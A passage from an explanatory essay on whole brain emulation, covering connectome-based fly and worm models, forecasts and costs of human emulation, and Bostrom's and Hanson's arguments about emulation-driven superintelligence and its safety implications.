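This is the best evidence so far that a brain's structure determines much of its function. The model used no measurements of individual neurons and had only one adjustable constant, yet it got many details of two behaviours right. But both behaviours are short chains from a sensation to a movement. According to Asimov Press, the team silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with feeding. The model also does not learn. Its connection strengths never change, so it would respond to the thousandth drop of sugar exactly as it did to the first.

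Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to modeling the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model covers 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. They took the connections between neurons from the connectome and found the missing parameters by training the network to detect motion in video. The model's neurons behaved as real ones had in dozens of earlier experiments, although the team had not fitted the model to recordings of neural activity. Srini Turaga, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2024) that scientists could now start with a guess about how the fly brain works before making any measurements.

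Training on a task could save a great deal of laboratory work, but only where researchers know what the task is. Motion detection is easy to specify, but nobody can write down a similar goal for most of the human cortex, so this method still needs some of the theoretical insight that Bostrom expected emulation to avoid. It also finds parameters that make a circuit work, which may differ from those of a particular animal. The difference matters a great deal if an emulation is meant to preserve someone's memories, though it matters little for a model of a typical fly.

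Flies may also be a favourable case. Mineault notes that their brains differ little between individuals and that wiring determines much of a fly's behaviour, whereas learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex. A model that ignores learning therefore loses less for a fly than for a mouse.

Some people expect emulations of larger brains to tolerate more errors. A commenter on the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off numbers. A single neuron in a worm may have a unique job, but most neurons in a brain with billions of them are probably more interchangeable. Another commenter answered that random errors tend to cancel out while systematic ones don't. A dose of LSD puts perhaps a microgram in the brain, or roughly ten molecules per synapse, and drastically changes a person's experience.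 An emulation that got one signalling system slightly wrong everywhere might be similarly far off. The first commenter replied that tests on small pieces of tissue would expose many such errors early, which is plausible for errors that show up within minutes.

### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. An animation next to it showed the fly's active neurons.

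Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon combined Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints, which another group had built from X-ray scans. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model calculates its response, and software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. One sets the walking speed, two steer and another extends the proboscis. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry such commands.

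The brain model sent something like "forward" or "left" to a controller, which moved the legs and which engineers had already trained to imitate a walking fly. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the legs, and Eon's model contained none of them. Eon's staff chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. They also described the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative", because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did. Hormones, hunger and learning were largely missing from the model.

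*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video is therefore almost no evidence about the brain model. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a fly's body. With an artificial network trained to translate between them, the fly walked. Turaga told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that a random network connected to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly.

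Brunton's team did not try a random network, which one of the paper's reviewers criticised. Another reviewer observed that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's wiring might have contributed a useful rhythm. The reviewers also noted that Eon had released no paper or code, so the team was criticising a method it could not examine. Still, the experiment shows that lifelike walking is very weak evidence of a lifelike brain when a trained network sits between the brain and the movement. A better test would be to scramble the connectome, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

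Eon's fly also became associated with a claim of 91% accuracy, but the company's technical account doesn't contain this number or describe a test that could have produced it. The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, instead says that the 2024 brain model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The 91% probably comes from the same 2024 research, in which case it is the share of tested predictions about taste and grooming circuits that agreed with experiments. It would not measure how much of a real fly's behaviour the virtual fly reproduces or how often it behaves correctly, and nobody has published either comparison.

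Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Some of the strongest objections came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

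The connectome of a male fly, released in September 2026, could make one of these shortcuts unnecessary. It includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, so a model could in principle use mapped neurons all the way from the senses through the brain to the muscles. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a separate group's map that also joins brain and cord.

Within days of the male map's release, programmers had it playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had trained on one song and could not play others. In several projects, a flexible trained network produced the behavior, and the connectome had little effect on it. He considers a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research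 problem.

### Which models qualify as emulations

None of these models meets the 2025 report's criteria for a minimal brain emulation. The table compares the two most complete ones with the top of each of the report's seven scales.

| Scale | Top of the scale | BAAIWorm | Shiu's fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Complete, verified connectome | Real map with fitted synapses | Real map with strengths estimated from synapse counts |
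| Neurons included | About the whole body | 136 of 302 | Nearly the whole brain |
| Cell types | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Individual shapes and 14 types of ion channel | Excitatory or inhibitory only |
| Plasticity | Full, including growth and loss of connections | None | None |
| Neuron model | Several compartments | Many compartments | A single point |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems | None | None |
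| Time resolution | Microseconds | Fine enough for ion channels | Fine enough for spikes |

Neither BAAIWorm nor Shiu's model qualifies as an emulation, because their networks never change and have no neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues place such networks at the "pure simulation" end of their scales for plasticity and neuromodulation. BAAIWorm also has far fewer than the 90% of neurons they require for a "whole brain" model. Shiu's model easily meets that threshold, but its neurons are very crude. Eon's fly gets the same ratings as the brain model inside it, because none of the seven scales covers the body. The human-sized simulations in China fail because their builders estimated the connections from MRI scans.

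Lappalainen's network was never presented as a whole brain. It comes closest to a partial emulation because it reproduces the activity inside one circuit as well as the output. However, its connections stay fixed after training, while a living fly's visual system adapts to what it sees.

A model could combine these strengths, for example by giving the fly's neurons several compartments, but finding the right values for those compartments would be hard. Direct recordings were available for five of BAAIWorm's 136 neurons, and a fly has thousands of cell types.

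### Zebrafish and mice

Young zebrafish may be the best animals for finding out what an emulation needs. They have about 100,000 neurons, which fire spikes as mammalian neurons do. They are also transparent, and researchers have recorded from about 80% of the brain at once, compared with about half of the worm's neurons.

Harvard, Janelia and Google have turned their recordings of one zebrafish into a public test called ZAPBench, for which researchers submit models that predict what the neurons will do next. At first, the models could use only past activity. Once the same fish's wiring is available, which Asimov Press expected in 2026, researchers can measure how much it improves the predictions. That would test the value of knowing the wiring far more directly than a video of a walking fly does.

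Zebrafish models cover only particular circuits. One uses the wiring between neurons to predict the neural activity that holds the eyes steady, and another has a virtual body that turns to follow moving scenery, as real fish do. Nobody has combined the whole brain, its measured activity and a body in one model.

Mouse research is much further behind. The largest mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or roughly 0.2% of the brain. Scientists recorded activity in that tissue before scanning it, but they have corrected the map for only a small fraction of the neurons. The detailed models that Asimov Press describes cover single regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons, and their builders had to infer much of the wiring statistically. The Fugaku run covered the whole mouse cortex and showed that a computer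 could handle a model of that size, but it didn't show that the model behaved like a mouse.

### Stanford's digital twin

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes Stanford's planned "digital twin" as a predictive model. More data would not turn it into an emulation. The team will run ten sets of experiments. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to scenes, remember them and describe what they experienced. Two kinds of non-invasive scanner will record their brain activity, one showing where it occurs and the other how it changes over time.

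The model would score at the bottom of the 2025 report's scale for connections, however accurate its predictions became. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models of this kind will even help explain how brains work.

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues tried a similar approach on the worm, training neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without using the connectome. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The results imply that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. An emulation with the right wiring and rules should need no extra recordings to run for longer, although small errors would still build up.

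### Forecasts for a human brain

Sandberg's 2014 model gives a median date of 2064 for the first human emulation. Of the scenarios that succeed, a quarter do so by 2053 and three-quarters by 2080, with only 2.4% before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough. If those count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 falls to about 40%. With the older computing data, the median is 2059, but about half of the scenarios never succeed.

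Sandberg's model assumes that large-scale scanning research begins at a random time within 30 years of 2014, and that scanning a human brain then takes about another decade. If the NIH programme to map mouse brains, launched in 2023, counts as the beginning, human scanning would be ready around 2033. That now looks far too early, since nobody has finished mapping a mouse brain. But the model's dates could also be too late, because it leaves out AI that speeds up the research, and it may overestimate the computing power needed if a five-compartment neuron is detailed enough. The dates are best read as what a well-informed supporter considered reasonable in 2014.

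Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives a newer forecast in Asimov Press. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

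He calls these dates optimistic and says the costs could be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten more years and a human one 20 to 50 more, which extends the range to nearly 2100. His budget for the human emulation assumes that scanning will become cheaper, since it is lower than his own estimate of about $100 billion for a first human wiring map at current equipment prices. He is forecasting a generic emulation built from many people's data, and a copy of one person with their memories would take longer.

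The forecast for small brains is the easiest to check and the most important, because the others depend on it. Three to eight years is an ambitious forecast because no existing model of such a brain learns, but the fly maps are finished and the zebrafish project shows how to collect matching recordings. Hayworth is less hopeful. He expects a true fly upload in years to decades, a mouse connectome in a decade or more, and a human upload in many decades or perhaps centuries. The forecasts differ partly because Hayworth counts a fly upload as a success only if every neuron in the model behaves as it would in the living fly.

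The 2026 LessWrong memo on hardware estimates that a human emulation would take six to twelve months or more after AI can do all the intellectual work involved. That time would be spent on physical work. The memo doesn't forecast a date.

Even with perfect planning, six months looks too short. Growing the neurons needed to find and check the update rules could take the full six months, and imaging a whole brain in that time would take about 32,000 light-sheet microscopes, twice as many as a one-year scan would need. Somebody would first have to build them and test the whole process on mice. A year is possible only if much of this equipment already exists and nearly everything works the first time. Several years seems more likely, which is still far sooner than Schons expects.

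Schons and the memo disagree mainly about how much AI can speed up the slow parts. His doubts are reasonable while people still run the laboratories and buy the equipment. If AI could also direct robots and run thousands of experiments at once, a long research programme might be much shorter, except for the steps that depend on chemistry and cell growth.

By late 2026, AI had advanced much faster than emulation. It was solving research-level problems in mathematics and writing most of the code at leading AI companies, while the most complete model of a fly still could not learn. Extending either trend for decades is risky, but the fast forecast for emulation assumes that AI reaches human level in research first. Under the slower forecasts, which don't assume this, AI has at least another twenty years to get there. A human emulation is therefore likely to come first only if AI progress stalls,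 or governments hold it back, long enough for neuroscience to catch up.

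## How human emulations could become superintelligent

An emulation of a person would start out about as intelligent as that person. Its operators could then try to surpass that level by running it faster, making many copies, or changing the emulated brain. Bostrom describes a corresponding form of superintelligence for each. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude, meaning at least a hundred times. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many kinds of work. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human but vastly better, much as a human thinks better than a chimpanzee.

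Bostrom argues that any one of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could in time develop the technology to create the others, so an emulation project might need to achieve only one. Running emulations faster or copying them mostly requires better or more computers, while editing an emulated brain to make it more intelligent also requires knowing what to change.

### Running faster

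Bostrom's main example is an emulation that runs ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic works, since ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds and four years of doctoral work about three and a half hours. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it fall for what Bostrom calls several hours. (A one-metre drop lasts about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.)

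Present hardware would probably limit a detailed emulation to about five times human speed. At that speed the book would take two hours and the doctorate nearly ten months, which falls far short of speed superintelligence. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, suggests that emulations might work 12 hours of each day they experience. At five times human speed, with no days off, such an emulation would still work about 21,900 hours a year, as much as 11 people in ordinary full-time jobs.

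At ten thousand times human speed, the computer would have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step in 10 nanoseconds. Updating the neurons alone would require 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 23 million H100s, more than half of the world's AI hardware. Those chips could not exchange signals in time, even if they sent them early, because a single hop across a network like LineShine's would take more than 100 steps and the average signal is due sooner than that.

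Physics does not rule out the higher speed. Bostrom points out that axons carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. A machine running ten thousand times as fast as a brain could therefore be up to 250 times as wide, or about 37 metres across, and still carry signals between distant regions quickly enough.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that even if transistors had to switch 1,000 times in a row to reproduce a single spike, a digital brain could still think 10,000 times as fast as a human. But this speed requires every neuron to have its own circuits, and on present machines each chip has to share its circuits among millions of neurons.

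For Bostrom's figure to hold, engineers would need to build a different kind of computer, with dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses, memory beside those circuits, and all of it in one building. Bostrom estimates that custom chips might improve performance by a factor of 10 to 100. If all of that improvement went into speed, an emulation that ran at five times human speed would instead run at 50 to 500 times human speed.

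Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at a thousand times human speed, and assumes that its cost would rise in proportion to its speed. On present hardware, that assumption soon fails because there is a maximum speed, beyond which extra chips can run more copies but cannot make any one of them faster.

A fast mind also has to wait for the physical world. If a project spends a fraction w of its time waiting for physical events, and thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

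1 ÷ [w + (1 − w)/k]

If a biology project spends 10% of its time waiting for cells to grow and the rest on thinking, then thinking five times faster would make the project 3.6 times faster overall, and thinking ten thousand times faster would make it just under 10 times faster. Mathematics involves almost no waiting, so nearly all of the extra speed would count.

### Making copies

Training a surgeon takes many years, but a copy of an emulated surgeon could be ready to work as soon as a computer had loaded the file. Each copy would also lower the scan's cost per emulation. If a $4 billion scan produced 1,000 emulations that each ran for five years, the scan would add only about $90 to the hourly cost of running each one.

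To show what sheer numbers of people might achieve, Bostrom imagines a planet with today's technology and a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such geniuses would be alive at once. He thinks science there would advance so quickly that the civilisation would count as a collective superintelligence.

The world has far too little hardware for emulations to reach those numbers. The world's AI hardware could hold roughly 640 to 1,070 of them at the end of 2026, and at five times human speed they could do the thinking of about 3,200 to 5,400 people. That would make a formidable company, but many existing organisations are larger. Running a million emulations would take roughly 1,000 to 1,500 times as much hardware.

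Copies of one person would also share that person's blind spots. Bostrom thinks this might not matter much economically, because each copy could train in a different field, and he suggests that a single scanned brain could be enough to capture most of the gains. But he doesn't expect that early emulations could exchange memories directly. Each brain stores what it has learned in its own way, so they would have to teach one another by talking and writing, as people do.

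### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson argues that copying emulations will push wages down once running one costs less than hiring a person. Suppose an emulated accountant earns $50 an hour and costs $10 an hour to run. Anyone who owns a copy can make $40 an hour by running another. The new copies compete for the same work, which lowers wages, and for the same computers, which raises the price of hardware. Copying stops being profitable when wages fall to the cost of running a copy. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time there are 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

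Ordinary workers would face the same falling wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why. Each additional worker adds less to output when the supply of machines, buildings and other resources stays the same. In a standard model where labour receives 60% of income, ten times as many workers using the same resources would produce about four times as much, but each would earn 40% of the previous wage.

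Hanson also expects the economy to double every few weeks. Today, factories can produce machines much faster than families can raise workers. With emulations, factories could produce both, because a new computer could hold a new worker. Hanson bases his estimate partly on how long factories need to produce their own mass in goods and partly on past growth. He estimates that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. If growth sped up again by the same factor as in either earlier transition, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days.

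Two past transitions are weak evidence for a third. The shortage of other resources that lowers wages would also slow growth. Epoch AI observes that doubling the US railway network would require extensive planning and slow permitting, whereas the world's computing capacity routinely doubles every few years. Power stations, mines and chip factories would have to grow quickly for the whole economy to double in weeks. Copying workers would not be enough to expand them that fast, though emulations might eventually automate the construction.

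A reviewer for Econlib (2016) objects that Hanson often infers emulations' behaviour from that of ordinary people, yet expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. The reviewer asks why employers wouldn't choose humble workaholics who serve them without complaint. This is a good reason to doubt Hanson's descriptions of emulation culture, but it strengthens the argument about wages, since such workers would probably accept lower pay.

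An economy with billions of skilled emulations could meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence even if each one were no smarter than the person it emulates. Such an economy would require hardware cheap enough for employers to want emulated workers.

### Copies that share goals

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour superorganisms, his term for groups of copies that work towards common aims and are willing to be deleted for them.

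An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was finished. Most people would refuse to work this way, but Shulman thinks it might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, because no copy would work while tired or bored.

Saving the emulation would be fairly cheap. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing 3.5 petabytes costs $70,000 a month, less than running the emulation for one hour on 43,800 H100s at $2 an hour each.

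Some people might agree to this arrangement. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The survey did not cover whether people would accept deletion if another copy of them was still running, which is closer to what a superorganism requires. Shulman adds that others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk their lives for their country.

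Regular deletion would also keep the group's goals stable, because no copy would live long enough for its values to drift. Once wages barely covered the cost of computing, even a modest productivity advantage could let the group price others out. If most emulations earned $10 an hour and paid $10 for computing, a group 20% more productive could offer $12. A country could ban such groups, but Shulman expects it to fall behind countries that allowed them.

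Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that people can coordinate without sharing values. He argued that contracts and property rights already achieve most of what Shulman describes, and that an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed. He added that when parts of a large organisation adapt to different conditions, their values tend to diverge too, so keeping those values the same takes constant checking. Replacing specialists with copies of one template would also, in his view, lose what each specialist had learned, because there would be no easy way to merge their minds.

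Shulman's method seems to work best for short, repetitive tasks. An emulation answering legal queries can start fresh each time, but one working as a scientist may need months to understand a problem, and deleting that copy loses anything it did not write down. Shulman would save new states after each period of learning, which preserves the knowledge but gradually produces different specialists, as Hanson says.

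Hanson concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but sees no reason to expect this across a whole civilisation. Collective superintelligence may not require easier cooperation on that scale. A few million well-organised experts could outperform every existing organisation while still relying on contracts, though paying for them is the more immediate problem.

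### What an hour of emulated work would cost

Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. An hour of work by an emulation running on them would therefore cost $40,000 at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed. A skilled professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive.

That chip count depends on pruning synapses. Keeping them all would take about 43,800 H100s and cost $87,600 an hour, which would also be the cost of each hour of work if the emulation ran at human speed. If spreading the computation across more chips let it run at ten times human speed, each hour of work would cost about $8,800, close to the original lower figure.

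Buying a suitable machine might be cheaper. A $600 million supercomputer that lasts five years costs about $13,700 an hour before electricity and staff. But a faithful emulation would need rest. If it worked only half the time, each working hour would cost twice as much, unless its operators used Shulman's method of restarting it from a rested state.

| Computer | Cost per hour of running | Cost per hour of work at human speed, without rest | With equal time for rest |
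|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 43,800 H100s at $2 an hour | $87,600 | $87,600 | $175,200 |
| $600 million supercomputer used for five years | $13,700 | $13,700 | $27,400 |

Chip rental prices usually differ too little between suppliers to change the result. An emulation running on 20,000 chips at five times human speed would match the cost of a professional at $200 an hour if each chip rented for 5 cents an hour.

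Hardware may be that cheap by the time anyone can build a human emulation. If the cost of suitable computing halved every three years, the original range of $8,000 to $40,000 would fall to $200 in about 16 to 23 years, or between 2042 and 2049. Schons's optimistic forecast puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s. Today's high costs are therefore weak evidence that emulations will always be more expensive than people.

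Synthetic AI is much harder for emulations to compete with. A language model would produce about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) to write a 2,000-word memo, which would cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. Even with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the memo would cost only $1 to $3. An emulation that spent two hours on it would cost $16,000 to $80,000. If each copy of a leading AI model needed 8 to 16 chips, the same 20,000 chips could run roughly 1,250 to 2,500 copies at once.

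AI is also getting cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs a dollar today would cost less than a cent in two years. For example, in less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

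Emulations would benefit from cheaper chips but little from the better algorithms and smaller models that reduce AI's costs. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more in total than human-level AI. Current trends are making that less likely.

### Editing the emulated brain

Bostrom begins his case for quality superintelligence by noting that small differences between brains can have large effects on ability. The human brain is only about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have complex language and advanced technology. People with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes but think normally in most other ways, which suggests that some abilities depend on specialised circuits. An emulation with circuits for engineering or programming as good as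 those most humans have for recognising tunes might solve problems that no human could.

Programmers could add neurons to one part of an emulation's cortex, or make existing neurons fire more easily, and observe the effects. If the change failed, they could restore the emulation from a saved copy, which no surgeon can do for a living patient. But they would still have to decide what to connect the new neurons to, because neurons added to an adult emulation wouldn't have developed connections through years of growth and learning, as those in a child's brain do.

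Small chemical changes can easily affect a mind. Anxiety drugs called benzodiazepines can impair the formation of new memories, and common antidepressants called SSRIs change how people process emotions. Some studies have linked a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT to differences in how people think, although the evidence is mixed. Yet some patients can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue, so a brain may tolerate damage in one place better than a slight chemical change everywhere.

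These examples show that minds are easy to alter, but are much weaker evidence that minds are easy to improve. No known drug makes an ordinary person vastly more intelligent. Thousands of genetic differences influence intelligence, most of them very slightly, so large gains would probably require many changes at once. Nobody knows how those changes would interact, or whether they would also affect the person's memory, motivation or character.

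Shulman suggests finding improvements by experimenting on thousands or millions of copies, keeping the best and deleting the rest. He expects most changes to the brain model to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Short tests might be affordable, since a million one-hour tests would cost $8 billion at $8,000 per hour of experience.

But some harmful effects would take months to appear. Following one copy through a year of experience at five times human speed would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million. Following 1,000 copies at once would need 20 million H100s, half the world's AI hardware. If the emulations were conscious, the experiments could also cause suffering on an enormous scale, and laws against that might prohibit such experiments.

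Bostrom proposes giving each enhancement to a small group first and having unenhanced copies examine the results. These copies could catch obvious confusion or cruelty, but they would find it harder to judge subtle changes in a mind much more intelligent than their own.

Hanson assumes that builders will be able to make only a limited set of useful adjustments to emulations, because they will not understand brains well enough to reorganise them. Bostrom also suggests that emulations might surpass humans only in speed and numbers and never achieve quality superintelligence. Quality is therefore the least certain of the three routes. Faster computers and more copies have fairly predictable effects, but nobody has a method for making an adult human brain much more intelligent.

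A more radical option is to replace parts of the emulation with specialised software. Bostrom imagines emulations handing arithmetic to one outside module, writing to another, and eventually their personal decisions to a third. This might produce superintelligence, but more and more of the intelligence would come from synthetic AI.

### If synthetic AI already exists

Hanson's emulation economy depends on AI being less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so that demand for emulated workers would stay strong for a long time. But AI will probably reach human level first, so employers are likely to have a cheaper alternative before they can hire any emulations.

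That also makes the faster hardware less likely. Chip companies design processors for AI because AI has customers. Dedicated circuits for emulating neurons would need a large market of their own, or a government willing to pay for them. Some people might pay to be emulated because they want to go on living, and a government might want particular human minds for work it did not trust AI to do. Either could produce a few very expensive emulations without creating the millions that a collective superintelligence might need.

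AI might help researchers find safe ways to edit an emulation. But an AI system capable of redesigning a human brain would be very advanced, and its developers could probably improve it more easily than they could improve an evolved brain. An emulated person could use AI tools instead, as ordinary people do, but the tools would then do most of the superhuman thinking.

Emulations could therefore become the first superintelligence only if something, such as a technical limit or an enforced government ban, kept synthetic AI below that level for a long time. During that period, researchers would have to finish developing emulation, and hardware would have to become cheap enough to run very large numbers of copies or fast enough to run fewer copies at hundreds of times the speed of a human brain. Successfully editing the emulations could reduce the hardware needed, but editing would be the most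 uncertain step.

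## Whether brain emulation research should be sped up

At present rates, human-level AI will probably arrive well before human emulation. Governments and donors could try to narrow the gap by paying for emulation research. Whether they should depends on which kind of machine intelligence is safest to have first, and on what else the research might produce along the way. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading guide, summarises Bostrom's discussion of this in chapter 14 of his book. He thinks the first arrival of machine intelligence would probably be less dangerous if it came through emulation. But synthetic AI would still follow, so he finds it unclear whether the total risk would fall.

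### Three supposed safety benefits

People have long experience of how humans behave, so an emulated human should be easier to predict than an unfamiliar machine. Bostrom replies that this experience would be much less useful once someone had edited the emulation, and that engineers could carefully design synthetic AI to be understandable. His second point is less convincing now, because developers train today's language models without designing their inner workings and then have to investigate what the training produced.

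The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* still favours AI on this point, arguing that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into testing it. That is true of a biological person, but an emulation's builders could also read the state of every simulated neuron. They would still lack the years of research into what such readings mean.

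The second benefit is that an emulation would inherit human values. Bostrom questions this benefit because a copy might be good enough to earn money long before it was faithful enough to keep the original's values, and because humans are often not very nice. An emulated person might also have the chance to become far more powerful than anyone in history, and good behaviour in ordinary life is limited evidence of how someone would handle such power.

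*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth 2017) is more optimistic. Eth expects the brain's resilience to make small errors tolerable, and thinks psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. He also expects the public to want unusually ethical people uploaded first. The memo reaches the opposite conclusion, based on how drugs and genes affect personality, and considers it quite possible that an uploaded person would be "effectively drunk or insane".

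A psychiatric interview would probably catch obvious confusion but miss the slow change in character that a small error in the update rules could cause. Eth's point about choosing ethical people is reasonable for the first few emulations, but he concedes that once emulations compete for work, employers will choose the most profitable ones.

The third benefit is a slower takeoff. Emulations might use hardware less efficiently than synthetic AI, which would leave less spare computing power for a sudden expansion. They might also surpass humans only in speed and numbers. Bostrom isn't sure that either reason holds. The reading guide adds that emulation might itself arrive abruptly, because its builders would be copying a finished design.

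### Spare hardware and competing powers

Bostrom thinks faster progress in hardware is probably bad overall. It brings machine intelligence sooner, and it lets developers succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they are building. It also increases the hardware overhang, so a new kind of mind can multiply before anyone has time to respond. Plentiful computing also gives small projects a better chance, and he expects them to be less careful.

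For emulations, the overhang looks modest if the detailed neuron model described earlier is about right. Today's AI hardware could hold about a thousand emulations at best. If the cost of computing halves every three years, the same money would buy enough hardware for about 200,000 by 2049. That is as many workers as a small city has, and running them all would leave no chips for AI. The takeoff could be much faster if simpler neuron models turn out to be enough.

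A slow takeoff also has the disadvantage of giving rivals time to catch up, which makes it more likely that several powers will have advanced machine intelligence at once. Bostrom calls this a multipolar outcome and contrasts it with a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent others from challenging it. He thinks a multipolar outcome is worse because competing powers find it harder to agree on caution. This objection to a slow takeoff is weaker for the many people who would be just as alarmed by a singleton.

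### Two dangerous steps instead of one

If emulations came first, synthetic AI would probably still follow, because its designers don't have to keep the architecture of a brain. Bostrom calls this the second transition. Humanity would then have to survive the arrival of both emulations and superintelligent AI, whereas it might face only one transition if synthetic AI came first.

A little arithmetic shows what has to be true for the longer route to be safer. Let a be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, b the chance when a world with emulations goes on to build synthetic AI, and c the chance when ordinary humans build it. Having emulations first reduces the total risk only if:

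1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) < c

Suppose the AI transition carries a 20% risk without emulations (c), and developing emulations first carries a 5% risk of its own (a). The risk from the AI transition after emulations (b) would then have to be below about 15.8%, so emulations would have to cut that risk by more than a fifth just to offset the risk they added. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of any of the three.

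Bostrom gives several reasons why b might be well below c. The second transition should be less explosive, since the new AI would appear in a world that already contained many fast minds. The control problem (keeping a superintelligence doing what its makers intend) is probably easier when the controllers are closer in ability to what they control. Emulations smarter than humans would also be better at solving it. And the group leading in emulation might get far enough ahead to develop AI without rivals close behind.

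Eth adds that emulations could help teach AI what people value. One method trains an AI by having people judge its behaviour, and fast emulations could supply many more judgements in a month than biological people can. He also draws on Hanson's prediction that most emulations would be more patient, less prone to mistakes and better at preparing for disasters than most people today. But Hanson also predicts a fiercely competitive economy, and Eth accepts that firms in it might treat safeguards as optional.

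Fast emulations could speed up AI development as well as safety research. At five times human speed, an emulated safety researcher gets five years of thinking done in one, but so does an emulated engineer trying to build more powerful AI. Steven Byrnes, a neuroscientist and AI safety researcher, makes the same objection to genetically enhanced humans. He expects they would be better at both kinds of research and would leave the overall situation much the same. Emulations reduce b only if more of their effort goes into safety, or if they are better than humans at agreeing to wait. A single careful project with a long lead might manage that, which is why Bostrom's worry about competing powers matters so much here.

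According to the reading guide, Bostrom thinks promoting emulation looks better to someone who:

- is pessimistic about humans solving the control problem by themselves
- is less worried about neuromorphic AI, the second transition and multipolar outcomes
- expects emulation and synthetic AI to become possible at about the same time
- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

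The expected timing is the easiest of these to check. Funding can change whether emulation or AI comes first only if the two are close in time, and Schons's optimistic forecast puts a human emulation more than twenty years away.

Bostrom also considers people who care mainly about those already alive. Most of those alive today will die within the century unless new technology extends their lives, so people with this view have reason to want both emulation and AI developed faster. The reading guide points out that this argument weakens as much longer lives become more likely. A person with a fair chance of living for a thousand years has much more to lose in a catastrophe, and should accept a delay that reduces the risk.

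### Neuromorphic AI and the three routes

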